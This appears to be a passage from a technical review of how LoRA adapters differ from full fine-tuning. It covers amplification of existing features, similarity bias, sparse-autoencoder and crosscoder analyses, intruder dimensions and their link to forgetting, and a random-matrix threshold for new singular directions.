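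W0 affects this first step only through G. The activations x come from pretrained layers, and the gradients g come back through pretrained layers, so both LoRA and full fine-tuning favour features that the model already represents strongly and directions that later layers already use. The random matrix A adds no further bias. If LoRA relies on existing features more than full fine-tuning does, the cause must be later steps or the limit on rank.

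From the second step on, A moves too. If G has barely changed, the second step adds η²γ²AGᵀG to A, which turns A's rows towards the input directions along which G is largest. Under plain gradient descent, A changes slowly at first because this update is proportional to the square of the learning rate.

Most LoRA users train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) approximate Adam by using only the sign of each gradient. Under this approximation, the first change to the weight matrix is −ηγ·sign(GAᵀ)A. For a single example, this change writes along sign(g) instead of g, and if the entries of g are Gaussian, the cosine between the two directions is only about 0.8. Adam can therefore write partly outside the directions that gradient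 descent would use. Adam also moves A as fast as B from the second step on, however small A's gradient is.

Chen and colleagues split each change in the adapter's output into three parts, due to the change in A, the change in B, and both together. They analysed very wide layers at high rank, with the learning rate set to keep the changes at a stable size. In this limit, the part due to B stays constant while the other two shrink in proportion to 1/√r, so the adapter increasingly behaves as if A were still at its random starting values and learns mainly what to write. If A instead starts at zero and B starts random, with γ fixed at 1, the adapter learns mainly what to read. The proofs assume one adapted layer, a loss on one example and a fixed number of steps, so they describe early training better than late training.

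Experiments on GPT-3 provide some evidence that A does not stay random. Hu and colleagues trained two rank-64 adapters from different random seeds and found that their A matrices shared several leading directions in the middle layer, whereas two random matrices shared none. Training must have moved both towards directions determined by the data and the pretrained model. Adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 also shared their top direction, but not most of the others, and the researchers thought these other directions might be mostly noise.

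### The amplification factor in GPT-3

The amplification view began with a measurement in the same paper. Hu and colleagues took the update to W_Q in layer 48 of GPT-3's 96 layers and found its r leading input directions V and output directions U. They then calculated UᵀW_QV, an r by r matrix showing how strongly the pretrained W_Q already mapped each of those input directions to each output direction. For comparison, they repeated the calculation with W_Q's own leading directions and with random ones. All sizes below are Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of squared entries), and the full W_Q has a norm of 61.95.

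| | Rank 4 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q along the update's directions | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| W_Q along its own leading directions | 21.67 | 37.71 |
| W_Q along random directions | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| The update itself | 6.91 | 3.57 |
| Update ÷ W_Q along the update's directions | about 21.5 | about 1.9 |

Hu and colleagues call the last row the amplification factor. They concluded that LoRA amplifies features that W_Q already contains but does not emphasise, by a factor of more than 20 at rank 4.

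The evidence for amplification is that, at rank 4, W_Q's existing gain along the update's directions was 0.32, sixteen times the 0.02 expected by chance. The amplification factor of 21.5 adds no further evidence because it is calculated by dividing by this existing gain. A new link would have an existing gain of zero and an infinite amplification factor, so a high factor could equally mean that the update created a link. The existing gain was also only 1.5% of W_Q's gain along its own leading directions.

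The measurement also does not separate amplification from new combinations. At rank 4, the table UᵀW_QV has sixteen entries, one for every pairing of an input direction with an output direction, but the update uses only four of these pairings. If most of the 0.32 comes from the other twelve, LoRA has paired existing directions in new ways. Because W_Q only affects which positions a head attends to, the result does not show whether adapters write new features into the residual stream. Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruder dimensions, which are evidence that LoRA can also produce new leading directions in the weights.

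*Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* connects the amplification view to performance by arguing that LoRA works well because its updates stay small, effectively low-rank and aligned with pretrained structure. An update's stable rank is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, and it roughly counts the directions that carry most of the update. Generalisation gets worse once the stable rank passes a threshold, which varies with the task and the model. Stable rank rises further past the threshold as training continues, so ordinary overfitting might cause both the rise and the worse generalisation.

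### Similarity bias and simplicity bias

*On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* compares the two methods more directly. It finds that full fine-tuning has a strong simplicity bias, favouring simpler features over more complex ones whatever the task. LoRA consistently favours features that were already common in the pretraining data, which the paper calls similarity bias.

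Suppose a model has to tell water birds from land birds, and most water birds in the fine-tuning pictures appear against water. The background is a simpler feature than the shape of the bill. If pretraining included many close-ups of birds, similarity bias would lead LoRA to use the bill's shape, and simplicity bias would lead full fine-tuning to use the background. If the pretraining pictures were mostly landscapes, both biases would lead to the background. The two biases lead to different features only when the simple features are not the familiar ones.

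Simplicity bias has a simple explanation in terms of gradients. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that training initially learns a misleading shortcut faster than the genuine feature when

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

Here β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the genuine feature, and α reflects how often the shortcut matches the correct label. If the shortcut is twice as strong as the genuine feature and matches the correct label 90% of the time, it scores 1.6 against the genuine feature's 1, so fine-tuning favors the shortcut.

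The optimizer also affects which features a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trained networks on images of digits with an added pixel that revealed the label. Plain stochastic gradient descent concentrated on whichever feature was more dominant, the digit or the pixel, which helped when the pixel was faint and hurt when it was bright. Muon, a newer optimizer, learned both features at the same time. A simplicity bias found in full fine-tuning with one optimizer might therefore be weaker with another.

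LoRA's limited rank plausibly causes its similarity bias. If the model already represents a feature strongly, a single read direction is enough to connect it to a new output. A feature the model doesn't yet compute may require coordinated changes to several matrices, and full fine-tuning has more capacity to make them. In their review, He and colleagues cite a finding that LoRA shifts a model's token predictions less than full fine-tuning does during instruction tuning, which would also fit a similarity bias.

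*Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that LoRA and full fine-tuning learn differently from the same data, though it compares examples, not features. On a language inference task, full fine-tuning of RoBERTa reduced the loss on every category of example, but under LoRA the loss rose on examples that human annotators had disagreed about. One possible explanation is that LoRA learned the general pattern, while full fine-tuning also had the capacity to learn the exceptions. Feng and colleagues made a similar argument about subliminal learning.

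Similarity bias does not seem to stop LoRA from relying on shortcuts. In *FiLoRA* (2026), removing the shortcut cues made the predictions of both LoRA and fully fine-tuned models substantially unstable. This is only weak evidence that the two methods don't differ, because a shortcut may be a feature the model already learned in pretraining.

Pretraining can also make features easier or harder to reuse. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) solves a very simple network, without LoRA, and finds four regimes that differ in how well fine-tuning can reuse old features and learn new ones. When the earlier layers start pretraining with smaller weights, the network can both reuse and refine its features during fine-tuning. This works best when the new task needs only some of the features learned in pretraining.

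### When the right feature is already there

If LoRA amplifies existing features, one might expect it to learn fastest when pretraining has already found the right one. Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026), in *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning*, prove that the opposite can happen. In their model, the correct answer depends on a single direction ω* in a d-dimensional input, through a fixed function φ:

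y = φ(ω*·x)

Pretraining has supplied part of this direction, μω*, where μ lies between 0 and 1. Fine-tuning freezes that part and trains a rank-one correction uω:

prediction = φ((μω* + uω)·x)

The number u starts close to zero, like B, and the unit vector ω starts in a random direction, like A. The ideal correction, (1 − μ)ω*, only amplifies what the model already has, but LoRA has to find ω* again from a random start because it cannot rescale the frozen part directly.

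The linear case, in which φ leaves its input unchanged, can be worked out by hand. Let m = ω·ω* be the overlap between the adapter's direction and the right one. The average squared error is

(1 − μ)² − 2(1 − μ)um + u²

While u and m are both small, they change at these rates (up to a common constant):

change in u = (1 − μ)m − u

change in m = (1 − μ)u

The factor 1 − μ is what pretraining left unlearned. The smaller it is, the weaker the signal pulling ω towards ω*. Solving the two equations shows that the adapter takes about 21 times as long to leave this search phase with μ = 0.9 as with μ = 0.5. The more thoroughly pretrained model starts with a much lower error, 0.01 against 0.25, but it is still in the search phase when the other model's error drops below its own.

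Nwemadji and colleagues found much the same for several common nonlinear functions. With ReLU, a little pretraining speeds up the search slightly, until μ reaches about 0.2. For some less common functions, the signal vanishes at a particular μ and the adapter never leaves the search phase. Training on squared labels for a while before switching back to the original ones prevents this. Squared labels also reverse the result in the linear case, so that stronger pretraining makes the search faster. The delay therefore depends on the training objective as well as on the adapter.

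They also pretrained small vision transformers on one image task and then used LoRA to adapt them to another. When the model moved from handwritten letters to pictures of clothing, accuracy on the clothing after 100 epochs of LoRA was 79.0% starting from pretraining checkpoint 2, 80.2% from checkpoint 5 and 77.5% from checkpoint 100, although accuracy on the letters rose throughout pretraining. When it moved from ordinary photographs to house numbers, accuracy on the house numbers was 40.3% starting from checkpoint 50 and 35.6% from checkpoint 200.

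These results agree with the theory only in outline. In the theory, pretraining and fine-tuning share the same target direction, and for the common functions the delay eventually ends. But the transformers switched to quite different tasks, and their features may have become too specialised. The theory also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent. Adam would partly make up for weak gradients, so the delay could be shorter in ordinary LoRA training.

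### When the adapter must learn a new direction

In *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model*, Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analyse a task that does require a new feature. Their model is a single attention head whose attention scores depend on a large matrix S. Pretraining estimates the true matrix S* from a number of sequences proportional to D², where D is the width of the model. The new task adds a rank-one term w*w*ᵀ, with w* drawn at random and independently of S*. LoRA has to learn w* from far fewer sequences, a number proportional to D.

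In the version with linear attention and fresh fine-tuning data, pretraining affects the adapter only through one number, the effective noise:

Δ_eff = Δ/2 + Q₀ − 2M + Q

Δ is the strength of the noise in the training targets. Q₀ and Q are the squared sizes of the true and learned matrices, suitably scaled, and M is their overlap. Q₀ − 2M + Q is the squared distance between the two matrices, so pretraining errors act on the adapter as extra noise. If Q₀ is 2, the extra noise is 2 when the model learned nothing, 0.5 when it learned the right matrix at half its proper size (Q = 0.5, M = 1), and 0 when pretraining was perfect.

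Better pretraining always helps LoRA in Duranthon and colleagues' model, but it can slow LoRA down in Nwemadji and colleagues' model. These results are compatible because Duranthon and colleagues calculate how good the adapter is once training has fully minimised the loss, without considering how long training takes.

Their theory also shows that test error can be high even when the adapter has found the right feature. This can happen when fine-tuning reuses sequences from pretraining with the same noise. If the pretrained model has memorised those sequences, its frozen part already accounts for the noise, so the adapter receives a clean signal and can recover w* accurately. On new sequences, however, the memorised noise is useless and the frozen part makes large errors, so the whole model performs badly. Researchers can measure the overlap with w* in a synthetic model because they chose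 w*, but in a language model they have to look for features in the activations.

### Dictionaries of features in adapted models

A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 10,000 instruction examples, applying LoRA to the attention matrices at ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32. He subtracted the original model's activations from the adapted model's at six layers and trained sparse autoencoders on the differences. He compared their dictionaries with Gemma Scope, an existing set of dictionaries for the original model.

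The new dictionaries reconstructed the differences much better, with a relative error between 0.34 and 0.65. Gemma Scope's error was above 1 everywhere, which is worse than predicting zero. Over 99% of the directions in the new dictionaries had a cosine similarity below 0.3 with every direction in Gemma Scope. Prasanth K concluded that LoRA features occupy a partly distinct space that existing interpretability tools may miss.

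A flawed comparison with chance undermines this conclusion. The average best match had a cosine of about 0.071, which the study compares with zero, the expected value for a single pair of random directions. But the best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.066, almost exactly the study's median. Most of the learned directions were therefore no closer to Gemma Scope than random vectors. They might be new features, but the result would be the same if most of the dictionary had gone unused and stayed near its random starting values, a common problem with sparse autoencoders.

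The study also compared the 256 leading directions of each pair of dictionaries and reported their average angle of about 74 degrees as confirmation that the two dictionaries were separate. Two random subspaces of that size would be about 77 degrees apart on average, so the dictionaries were slightly closer than chance.

Gemma Scope's poor reconstruction is also weak evidence for new features. Its autoencoders were trained on whole activations, and their offsets and thresholds suit those. They could reconstruct a difference between two activations poorly even if it consisted entirely of old features. The difference also includes changes in the pretrained layers' outputs caused by their changed inputs, although the study assumes it contains only the adapter's own output BAx. Those changes may be part of the reason the difference grew about eighteenfold between layers 5 and 38.

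Even with a well-trained dictionary, a new combination of old features could look like a new feature. If fine-tuning always strengthens twelve perpendicular old features together by the same amount, a sparse autoencoder can represent the whole change with one direction. That direction has a cosine of 1/√12, or about 0.29, with each of the twelve, which is below the study's cutoff of 0.3. A dictionary trained on activation differences can show that the change has a regular structure and suggest directions to test. To show that one of these directions is new, researchers would also have to rule out that it is a combination of a few old features.

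Crosscoders come closer to a direct comparison, because they learn one dictionary for both models. Each entry has a single level of activity but two output directions, d_base for the original model and d_ft for the fine-tuned one. The relative decoder norm compares their lengths:

R = |d_base| / (|d_base| + |d_ft|)

An R of 0.5 means that both models use the entry equally, and an R near 0 means that only the fine-tuned model uses it. If fine-tuning doubles a feature's strength without changing its direction, R is 1/3. In principle, a crosscoder can therefore distinguish strengthening a feature from creating one.

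In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain why standard crosscoders fail on narrowly fine-tuned models. Crosscoders are trained to reconstruct accurately, and the rare, small changes from fine-tuning contribute little to the training objective, so the dictionary fills up with features that both models share. Their version adds a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the models and reserves 80% of the dictionary for predicting that difference. They tested it on ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on false facts, harmful advice, a word-guessing game or number lists.

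In each model, adding or subtracting the directions of the three reserved entries with the highest relative decoder norm could change the fine-tuned behaviour. In misaligned models, one of these entries responded to sexualised role-play and risky finance, and another to apologies and refusals. In a model trained on number lists to express a liking for cats, an entry responded to cats together with structured numbers.

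A feature in the reserved part of the dictionary is not necessarily new. Kassem and colleagues use only the reserved entries to predict the difference between the models, so an old feature that fine-tuning merely amplified has to appear there too. The entry for apologies and refusals is very probably an example, since chat models apologise and refuse before any such fine-tuning.

Kassem and colleagues therefore also add the directions they find to the original model. If the fine-tuned behaviour appears, the original model's later layers can already use that direction. Adding Blank and colleagues' steering vector for cats to the original model gave it the preference without any fine-tuning. This test cannot show whether the original model ever produced the direction by itself. Researchers would have to search its activations on a wide range of text to find out, and they could still miss a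 rare feature.

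## New leading directions in the weights after LoRA

Shuttleworth and colleagues compared models' weights before and after fine-tuning, which requires no text, whereas searching activations for new features requires a great deal. They found that LoRA often produced intruder dimensions, which are leading singular vectors unlike those of the pretrained weights, and that full fine-tuning almost never did. They also argued that intruder dimensions cause forgetting.

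### How to detect an intruder

Let x₁, x₂, … be the output directions of W0, and y₁, y₂, … those of the fine-tuned matrix W, in order of singular value. The direction yⱼ is an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every xᵢ is below a threshold ε:

maxᵢ |cos(yⱼ, xᵢ)| < ε

To count the intruders in a model, Shuttleworth and colleagues go through its weight matrices one at a time:

1. Compute the singular value decompositions of W0 and W.
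2. Take the k output directions of W with the largest singular values.
3. Compare each of these with all the output directions of W0 and note the highest cosine similarity.
4. Count the direction as an intruder if even this best match is below ε.

The model's total is the sum over all its matrices. Shuttleworth and colleagues defined the test using the plain cosine, but a singular value decomposition determines each singular vector only up to sign, so a cosine of −1 is also a perfect match. *Beyond LoRA* (2026) uses the absolute value instead, as above.

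The researcher chooses k and ε. Shuttleworth and colleagues mostly used k = 10, so an intruder had to be among a matrix's ten strongest directions, and they tried a wide range of thresholds. What counts as low similarity depends on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, every unit vector has a cosine of at least 0.71 with one of two perpendicular axes, so a 2 by 2 matrix can't contain an intruder at ε = 0.5. In 4,096 dimensions, the best match can be as low as 0.016, and for a random direction it is typically about 0.06. A threshold of 0.5 therefore also includes directions that match a pretrained direction much more closely than a random one typically would.

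### Which models have them

Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks from 1 to 64, and reached similar accuracy with each. LoRA consistently produced intruders at ranks up to 16, but few or none at rank 64. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any, even at thresholds between about 0.6 and 0.9. In LLaMA2-7B models that other researchers had adapted to mathematics or code, LoRA produced intruders at ranks as high as 256, though a mathematics model of rank 2048 had none. Full fine-tuning on code produced some at high thresholds, but far fewer than LoRA. Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest that code differs more from the pretraining text and so requires larger changes.

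Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, repeated the count on newer models, with k = 10 and ε = 0.5. Full fine-tuning left intruders in 0.5% of the matrices of Qwen2.5-7B and in none of those of Llama-3.1-8B. With LoRA at rank 256, the share of matrices with an intruder was 8–17% in these two models, 0% in OLMo-2-7B and 91% in Mistral-7B. It was 45% in Mamba-2.8b, which has no attention, so intruders also occur outside transformers. The contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning remained, but the share of matrices with intruders after LoRA depended heavily on the pretrained model.

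Intruders disappeared from RoBERTa at higher ranks, but a lower learning rate may explain much of that improvement. Shuttleworth and colleagues set α = 2r and held the product of α and the learning rate fixed, so their rank-64 adapter trained at 1/64 of the learning rate of their rank-one adapter. Xie and Alanwar also set α = 2r but used the same learning rate at every rank. They found the opposite trend in Mistral, where the share of matrices with an intruder rose from 49% at rank 8 to 91% at rank 256.

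### What makes them more common

Intruders develop gradually. When Shuttleworth and colleagues tracked a LoRA matrix through training, the intruder's singular value kept growing and its direction kept changing. At rank 8, training on more data produced more intruders, while at rank 1 the number levelled off. When training covered several tasks in turn, each task added new intruders. The random seed made almost no difference.

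Shuttleworth and colleagues also found that higher learning rates produced more intruders. They trained RoBERTa at rank 8 with different learning rates on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. After five epochs, the models had similar accuracy but very different numbers of intruders. However, the lowest learning rates slowed convergence and made the best accuracy harder to reach.

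With α fixed at 8, every rank had intruders, including ranks that had few or none with α = 2r. This was true even at rank 64, where fixing α at 8 lowers γ from 2 to 1/8 and might be expected to make the update gentler. It seems to have happened because the update also became concentrated in fewer directions. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured the update's effective rank, which estimates how many directions it uses from how evenly its singular values are spread. For a rank-768 adapter, the effective rank was above 100 with α = 2r and below 50 with α = 8. The models with α = 8 were about as accurate on the target task but forgot more.

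Part of this concentration comes from multiplying B and A. If B and A each have singular values 2 and 1, and their strong directions line up, the product has singular values 4 and 1. To test whether this matters, Shuttleworth and colleagues set all of A's singular values to 1, froze A and trained only B, so that BA had the same singular values as B. The number of leading intruders fell sharply.

All these counts come from supervised fine-tuning and may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, using rank-16 adapters on mathematical problems. Reinforcement learning concentrated the update in fewer directions at every learning rate, whereas supervised fine-tuning at moderate learning rates spread it across more directions after about 25 steps. A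 more concentrated update should produce more intruders, but developers usually run reinforcement learning at much lower learning rates, which should produce fewer. The study did not count intruders, so the net effect is unknown.

### The correlation with forgetting

In the learning-rate experiment on RoBERTa, Shuttleworth and colleagues also measured the model's loss on pretraining text after each epoch. The number of intruders and the amount of forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.971, so sorting the checkpoints by either one gives almost the same order. For LLaMA2-7B, the correlation across training epochs was weaker (0.59) but still significant. Neither model showed a significant correlation between the number of intruders and accuracy on the target task (−0.34 and −0.32). LoRA generally forgot less than full fine-tuning in these experiments, but at high learning rates it had many intruders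 and forgot more.

The figure of 0.971 does not prove that intruders cause forgetting, because a higher learning rate moves the weights further, which could create intruders and damage old knowledge separately. More epochs could do the same within each run. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* reports that higher learning rates also deepened a collapse in the recall of old facts, which partly reversed once the model had learned the new ones. Xie and Alanwar's experiments have the same ambiguity. When they halved the learning rate for Mistral at rank 256, the share of matrices with an intruder fell from 91% to 27%, and the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the average prediction loss) on encyclopedic text fell from 4.71 to 1.12. The model's score on school mathematics problems did not fall.

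### Scaling the intruders down

To test for causation, Shuttleworth and colleagues edited the intruders after training. In every matrix that had one, they took the intruder with the largest singular value σ, together with its output direction u and input direction v, and replaced W with

W + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Setting λ = 1 changes nothing, λ = 0 removes the term and λ = 2 doubles it. The table shows some of the results. Forgetting here means how much fine-tuning had raised the loss on pretraining text. The tasks are recognising duplicate questions (QQP), checking claims against evidence (FEVER), mathematics (MetaMath) and programming (Magicoder).

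| Model and task | Rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 1 | −0.6% | −11.0% | −8.3% | −14.5% |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 8 | 0.0% | −33.2% | −1.6% | −50.6% |
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 8 | +1.3% | −9.7% | −1.0% | −15.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, MetaMath | 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, MetaMath | 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
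| LLaMA2-7B, Magicoder | 256 | −0.9% | −7.0% | −4.3% | −12.8% |

For LLaMA2-7B, Shuttleworth and colleagues highlight the result on MetaMath at rank 256, where scaling the intruders by λ = 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting with almost no loss of accuracy. The same factor reduced accuracy much more at rank 16. A moderate reduction, with λ = 0.7, lowered accuracy only slightly in nearly every case. Scaling the intruders up to λ = 1.5 increased forgetting considerably, while accuracy on the target task stayed roughly flat.

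The control experiment was to scale down a neighbouring singular vector that came from pretraining and had a similar singular value. This made forgetting worse, and accuracy fell more sharply than it did when the intruder was scaled down. The benefit of scaling down the intruder therefore depends on which leading direction is shrunk.

Setting λ to 0 does not restore the pretrained model, even at rank 1. Some matrices have no intruder to remove, and others may have several. The term σuvᵀ also differs from the adapter's update, because adding the update to the pretrained matrix mixes it with the pretrained terms. Deleting an intruder can therefore remove some of the original mapping and leave part of the update in the other singular vectors.

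### New vectors and new features

An intruder can be a new mix of old directions rather than a feature the model lacked. If the output directions of W0 span the whole output space, the squares of yⱼ's cosines with them add up to 1. At ε = 0.5, each square is below 0.25, so an intruder must combine at least five old directions. An equal mix of five has a cosine of 0.45 with each and counts as an intruder, even though W0 can already produce all five. Part of an intruder can lie outside what W0 could produce only if W0's output directions don't span the output space. This is the case for the first feed-forward matrix, which has more outputs than inputs.

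Wang, Gu and Huang (2025), in *VeFA*, object to the cosine test for another reason. Reordering a network's hidden units changes the cosines without changing what the network computes. They instead call a direction an intruder only if very little of it lies in the subspace spanned by W0's main output directions. Under this definition, the mix of five would not count either, provided all five were among the main directions. Fine-tuning is unlikely to reorder the hidden units, since it starts from the pretrained weights, but a milder version of the problem is realistic. When two singular values are nearly equal, a slight update can rotate their vectors a long way within the plane they share while barely affecting the matrix's output.

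The test can also miss large changes. Xie and Alanwar added strong artificial updates along pretrained directions that had ranked well below the top. A new leading singular value appeared, but the test never found an intruder because the direction was already present in the pretrained weights. The test would also miss an adapter that made a minor pretrained feature dominant, although this could change the model's behaviour just as much.

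### Size or novelty

The scaling experiment changes an intruder's size but not its direction, so it shows that size matters. Evidence on whether the direction's novelty matters has to come from the control, which shrinks a neighbouring vector. But that vector belongs to what the model learned in pretraining, so we would expect shrinking it to damage old knowledge. Shrinking some other part of the fine-tuning update, or all of it, would be a more informative comparison.

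Shrinking the whole update should also work, because the pretrained weights are near a minimum of the pretraining loss and the fine-tuned weights are near a minimum of the task's loss. If we keep a fraction s of the update and treat both losses as quadratic, forgetting is proportional to s² and the lost learning to (1 − s)². With s = 0.7, forgetting falls by 51% and 9% of the learning is lost. With s = 0.5, forgetting falls by 75% and 25% of the learning is lost.

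*A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports measurements close to this, from a Qwen model that had been retrained on Korean. Moving its weights halfway back to their original values reversed 81.0% of the forgetting and lost 29.9% of the new learning. Moving them only 5% of the way reversed 11.4% and lost 1.0%. A large drop in forgetting for a small drop in accuracy is therefore not specific to intruders. Xie and Alanwar's results on Mistral support this. Limiting each layer's update strength separately cut forgetting by 62%, but reducing every layer's α by the same factor, to the same average strength, did about as well.

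In *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, Wi and Park (2026) attribute forgetting solely to the size of the LoRA adapter's singular values. As they trained an adapter on RoBERTa, its singular values grew and accuracy on pretraining text fell. Capping the singular values reduced the forgetting. They also derive a bound under which larger singular values make the weights less probable given the pretraining data. The bound is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model is to each change in its weights. In a large network, some changes to the weights have almost no effect, so this eigenvalue is close to zero and the bound guarantees very little, which makes the experiments stronger evidence than the theorem.

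Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, challenge the importance of new directions more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a mixture of mathematics, translation and Hausa instructions, with rank-896 adapters on one type of feed-forward matrix. In some runs, they added a penalty that pushed the adapter to use its directions more evenly. They then measured the share of the fine-tuned matrix's total singular value that lay on directions with no close match in W0. This share was 0.96 for ordinary LoRA, 0.97 with the penalty and 0.94 when they trained the matrices in full. Yet the penalty reduced LoRA's perplexity on encyclopedic text from 19.6 to 14.6.

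These shares differ from intruder counts because Sawada and Goyal compared input directions instead of output directions, examined all of them instead of only the top ten, and required a cosine of at least 0.9 for a match. Even harmless updates will produce directions that fail this test low in the ranking, where singular values are close together. The result shows that the share of unfamiliar directions in a matrix does not determine how much the model forgets. It leaves open whether a few dominant intruders are especially harmful.

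The large components of an update may not be the ones to reduce. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) describes a repair that keeps the large singular components of the fine-tuning update, on the assumption that they carry the new task, and reverts the small ones.

### Forgetting without intruders

Intruder dimensions aren't necessary for forgetting, because full fine-tuning also causes it, usually without any intruders. They don't account for all of LoRA's forgetting either. When Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled down the top intruders, they removed only 12% to 52% of it, even with the most effective value of λ they tabulate for each model. Some of the rest could come from other intruders in the same matrices, which they did not scale down. The abstract of the paper's NeurIPS 2025 version nevertheless describes LoRA's forgetting as "vastly localized" to the intruder dimension.

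The best evidence that intruders do more harm than other changes of the same size comes from an experiment by Xie and Alanwar. For each layer, they calculated from the pretrained weights how strong an update must be before an intruder should appear. They doubled the adapter's strength in Mistral only in the layers where doubling would push the update past that threshold. Perplexity on encyclopedic text rose from 4.9 to 9,340. Adding the same total change to the other layers instead raised it to only 39.

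Xie and Alanwar describe this as a 240-fold difference. Perplexity exaggerates such gaps because it is the exponential of the prediction loss. Measured by the loss itself, the increase was about 3.6 times as large. In Qwen and Llama, the rise in perplexity differed by a factor of only about 1.5. The comparison is also between different layers, and the model may depend more on some layers than on others.

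## How strong an update must be before a new direction appears

Xie and Alanwar used a formula to choose which of Mistral's layers to strengthen. It predicts how strong a LoRA update must be to produce an intruder dimension. Applying it requires only the singular values of the pretrained matrix and the strength of the update. The formula also helps explain why full fine-tuning rarely produces intruders, and why two groups of researchers found opposite effects of rank.

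### Deriving the threshold

Take a square pretrained matrix W0 with n rows, singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, output directions uᵢ and input directions vᵢ. Add a rank-one update θbaᵀ, where a and b are unit vectors and θ is the strength. Such an update is known as a spike. If the sum has a singular value z with output direction y and input direction x, then by definition

(W0 + θbaᵀ)x = zy

(W0 + θbaᵀ)ᵀy = zx

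Solving these for the component of y along uᵢ gives

y·uᵢ = θ[z(a·x)(b·uᵢ) + σᵢ(b·y)(a·vᵢ)] / (z² − σᵢ²)

Now multiply both sides by b·uᵢ and add up over all i, which turns the left side into b·y. The right side simplifies if a and b point in random directions relative to the singular vectors of W0. In that case each (b·uᵢ)² is about 1/n, while the products (a·vᵢ)(b·uᵢ) are positive as often as negative and cancel out. This leaves

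b·y = θφ(z)(a·x), where φ(z) is the average of z/(z² − σᵢ²) over all i

The same steps for x give a·x = θφ(z)(b·y). Combining the two, φ(z)² = 1/θ². For a rectangular matrix the condition becomes

D(z) = 1/θ², where D(z) = φ(z)[cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z]

Here c is the shorter side of the matrix divided by the longer one, so c = 1 is the square case. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved that this condition holds in the limit of very large matrices if the rank of the update stays fixed. Xie and Alanwar applied it to the measured singular values of real layers.

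Above σ₁, D(z) falls steadily towards zero as z increases. A strong spike makes 1/θ² small, so the equation D(z) = 1/θ² has a solution clearly above σ₁, and a new leading singular value appears there. There is no such solution if θ is below the critical strength θ̄ = 1/√D(z₀), where z₀ is a point just above σ₁.

To apply this to LoRA, multiply a trained adapter's update by a number s. Its strength is then sγσ₁(BA), where σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of BA, and it reaches the threshold at

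s* = θ̄/(γσ₁(BA))

If s* is 2, the update would have to be twice as strong as it is to produce an intruder. If s* is below 1, the deployed adapter should already have one.

The formula has no parameters fitted to data, but Xie and Alanwar had to choose how far above σ₁ to put z₀, because at σ₁ itself φ(z) is infinite and the threshold would be zero. Moving z₀ from 0.01% to 3% above σ₁ changed the threshold of a typical layer by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in five of their models, and by more in two others. That uncertainty is sizeable, since their main test requires the prediction to be right only to within a factor of two.

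### A random matrix worked by hand

Suppose W0 is a large square matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, scaled so that its singular values fill the range from 0 to 2. For this matrix,

φ(z) = (z − √(z² − 4))/2

At the top of the range φ(2) = 1, so θ̄ = 1. A spike slightly more than half as strong as the top singular value therefore produces a new singular value above it. Above the threshold, solving φ(z) = 1/θ gives z = θ + 1/θ, so a spike of strength 1.5 produces a singular value of 1.5 + 1/1.5, or about 2.17. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also calculated how closely the new output direction matches b. In this example, the cosine between the two directions is √(1 − 1/θ²).

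| Spike strength θ | Leading singular value | Cosine of leading output direction with b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.75 |
| 3.0 | 3.33 | 0.94 |

A spike of θ = 1.5 can produce a singular value above 2 because the new singular vectors tilt to include some of W0's contribution, which adds the extra 1/θ. The part of the new output direction that does not lie along b is spread thinly across many pretrained directions. None of them closely matches the new direction, so it counts as an intruder.

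Below the threshold, the spike still changes the layer's output. With θ = 0.8, the update adds 0.8b(a·x) to the output for every input x, even though no leading singular vector resembles b. This change is proportional to θ both below and above the threshold, so the derivation doesn't imply that forgetting should begin at the threshold. Experiments would have to test whether it does.

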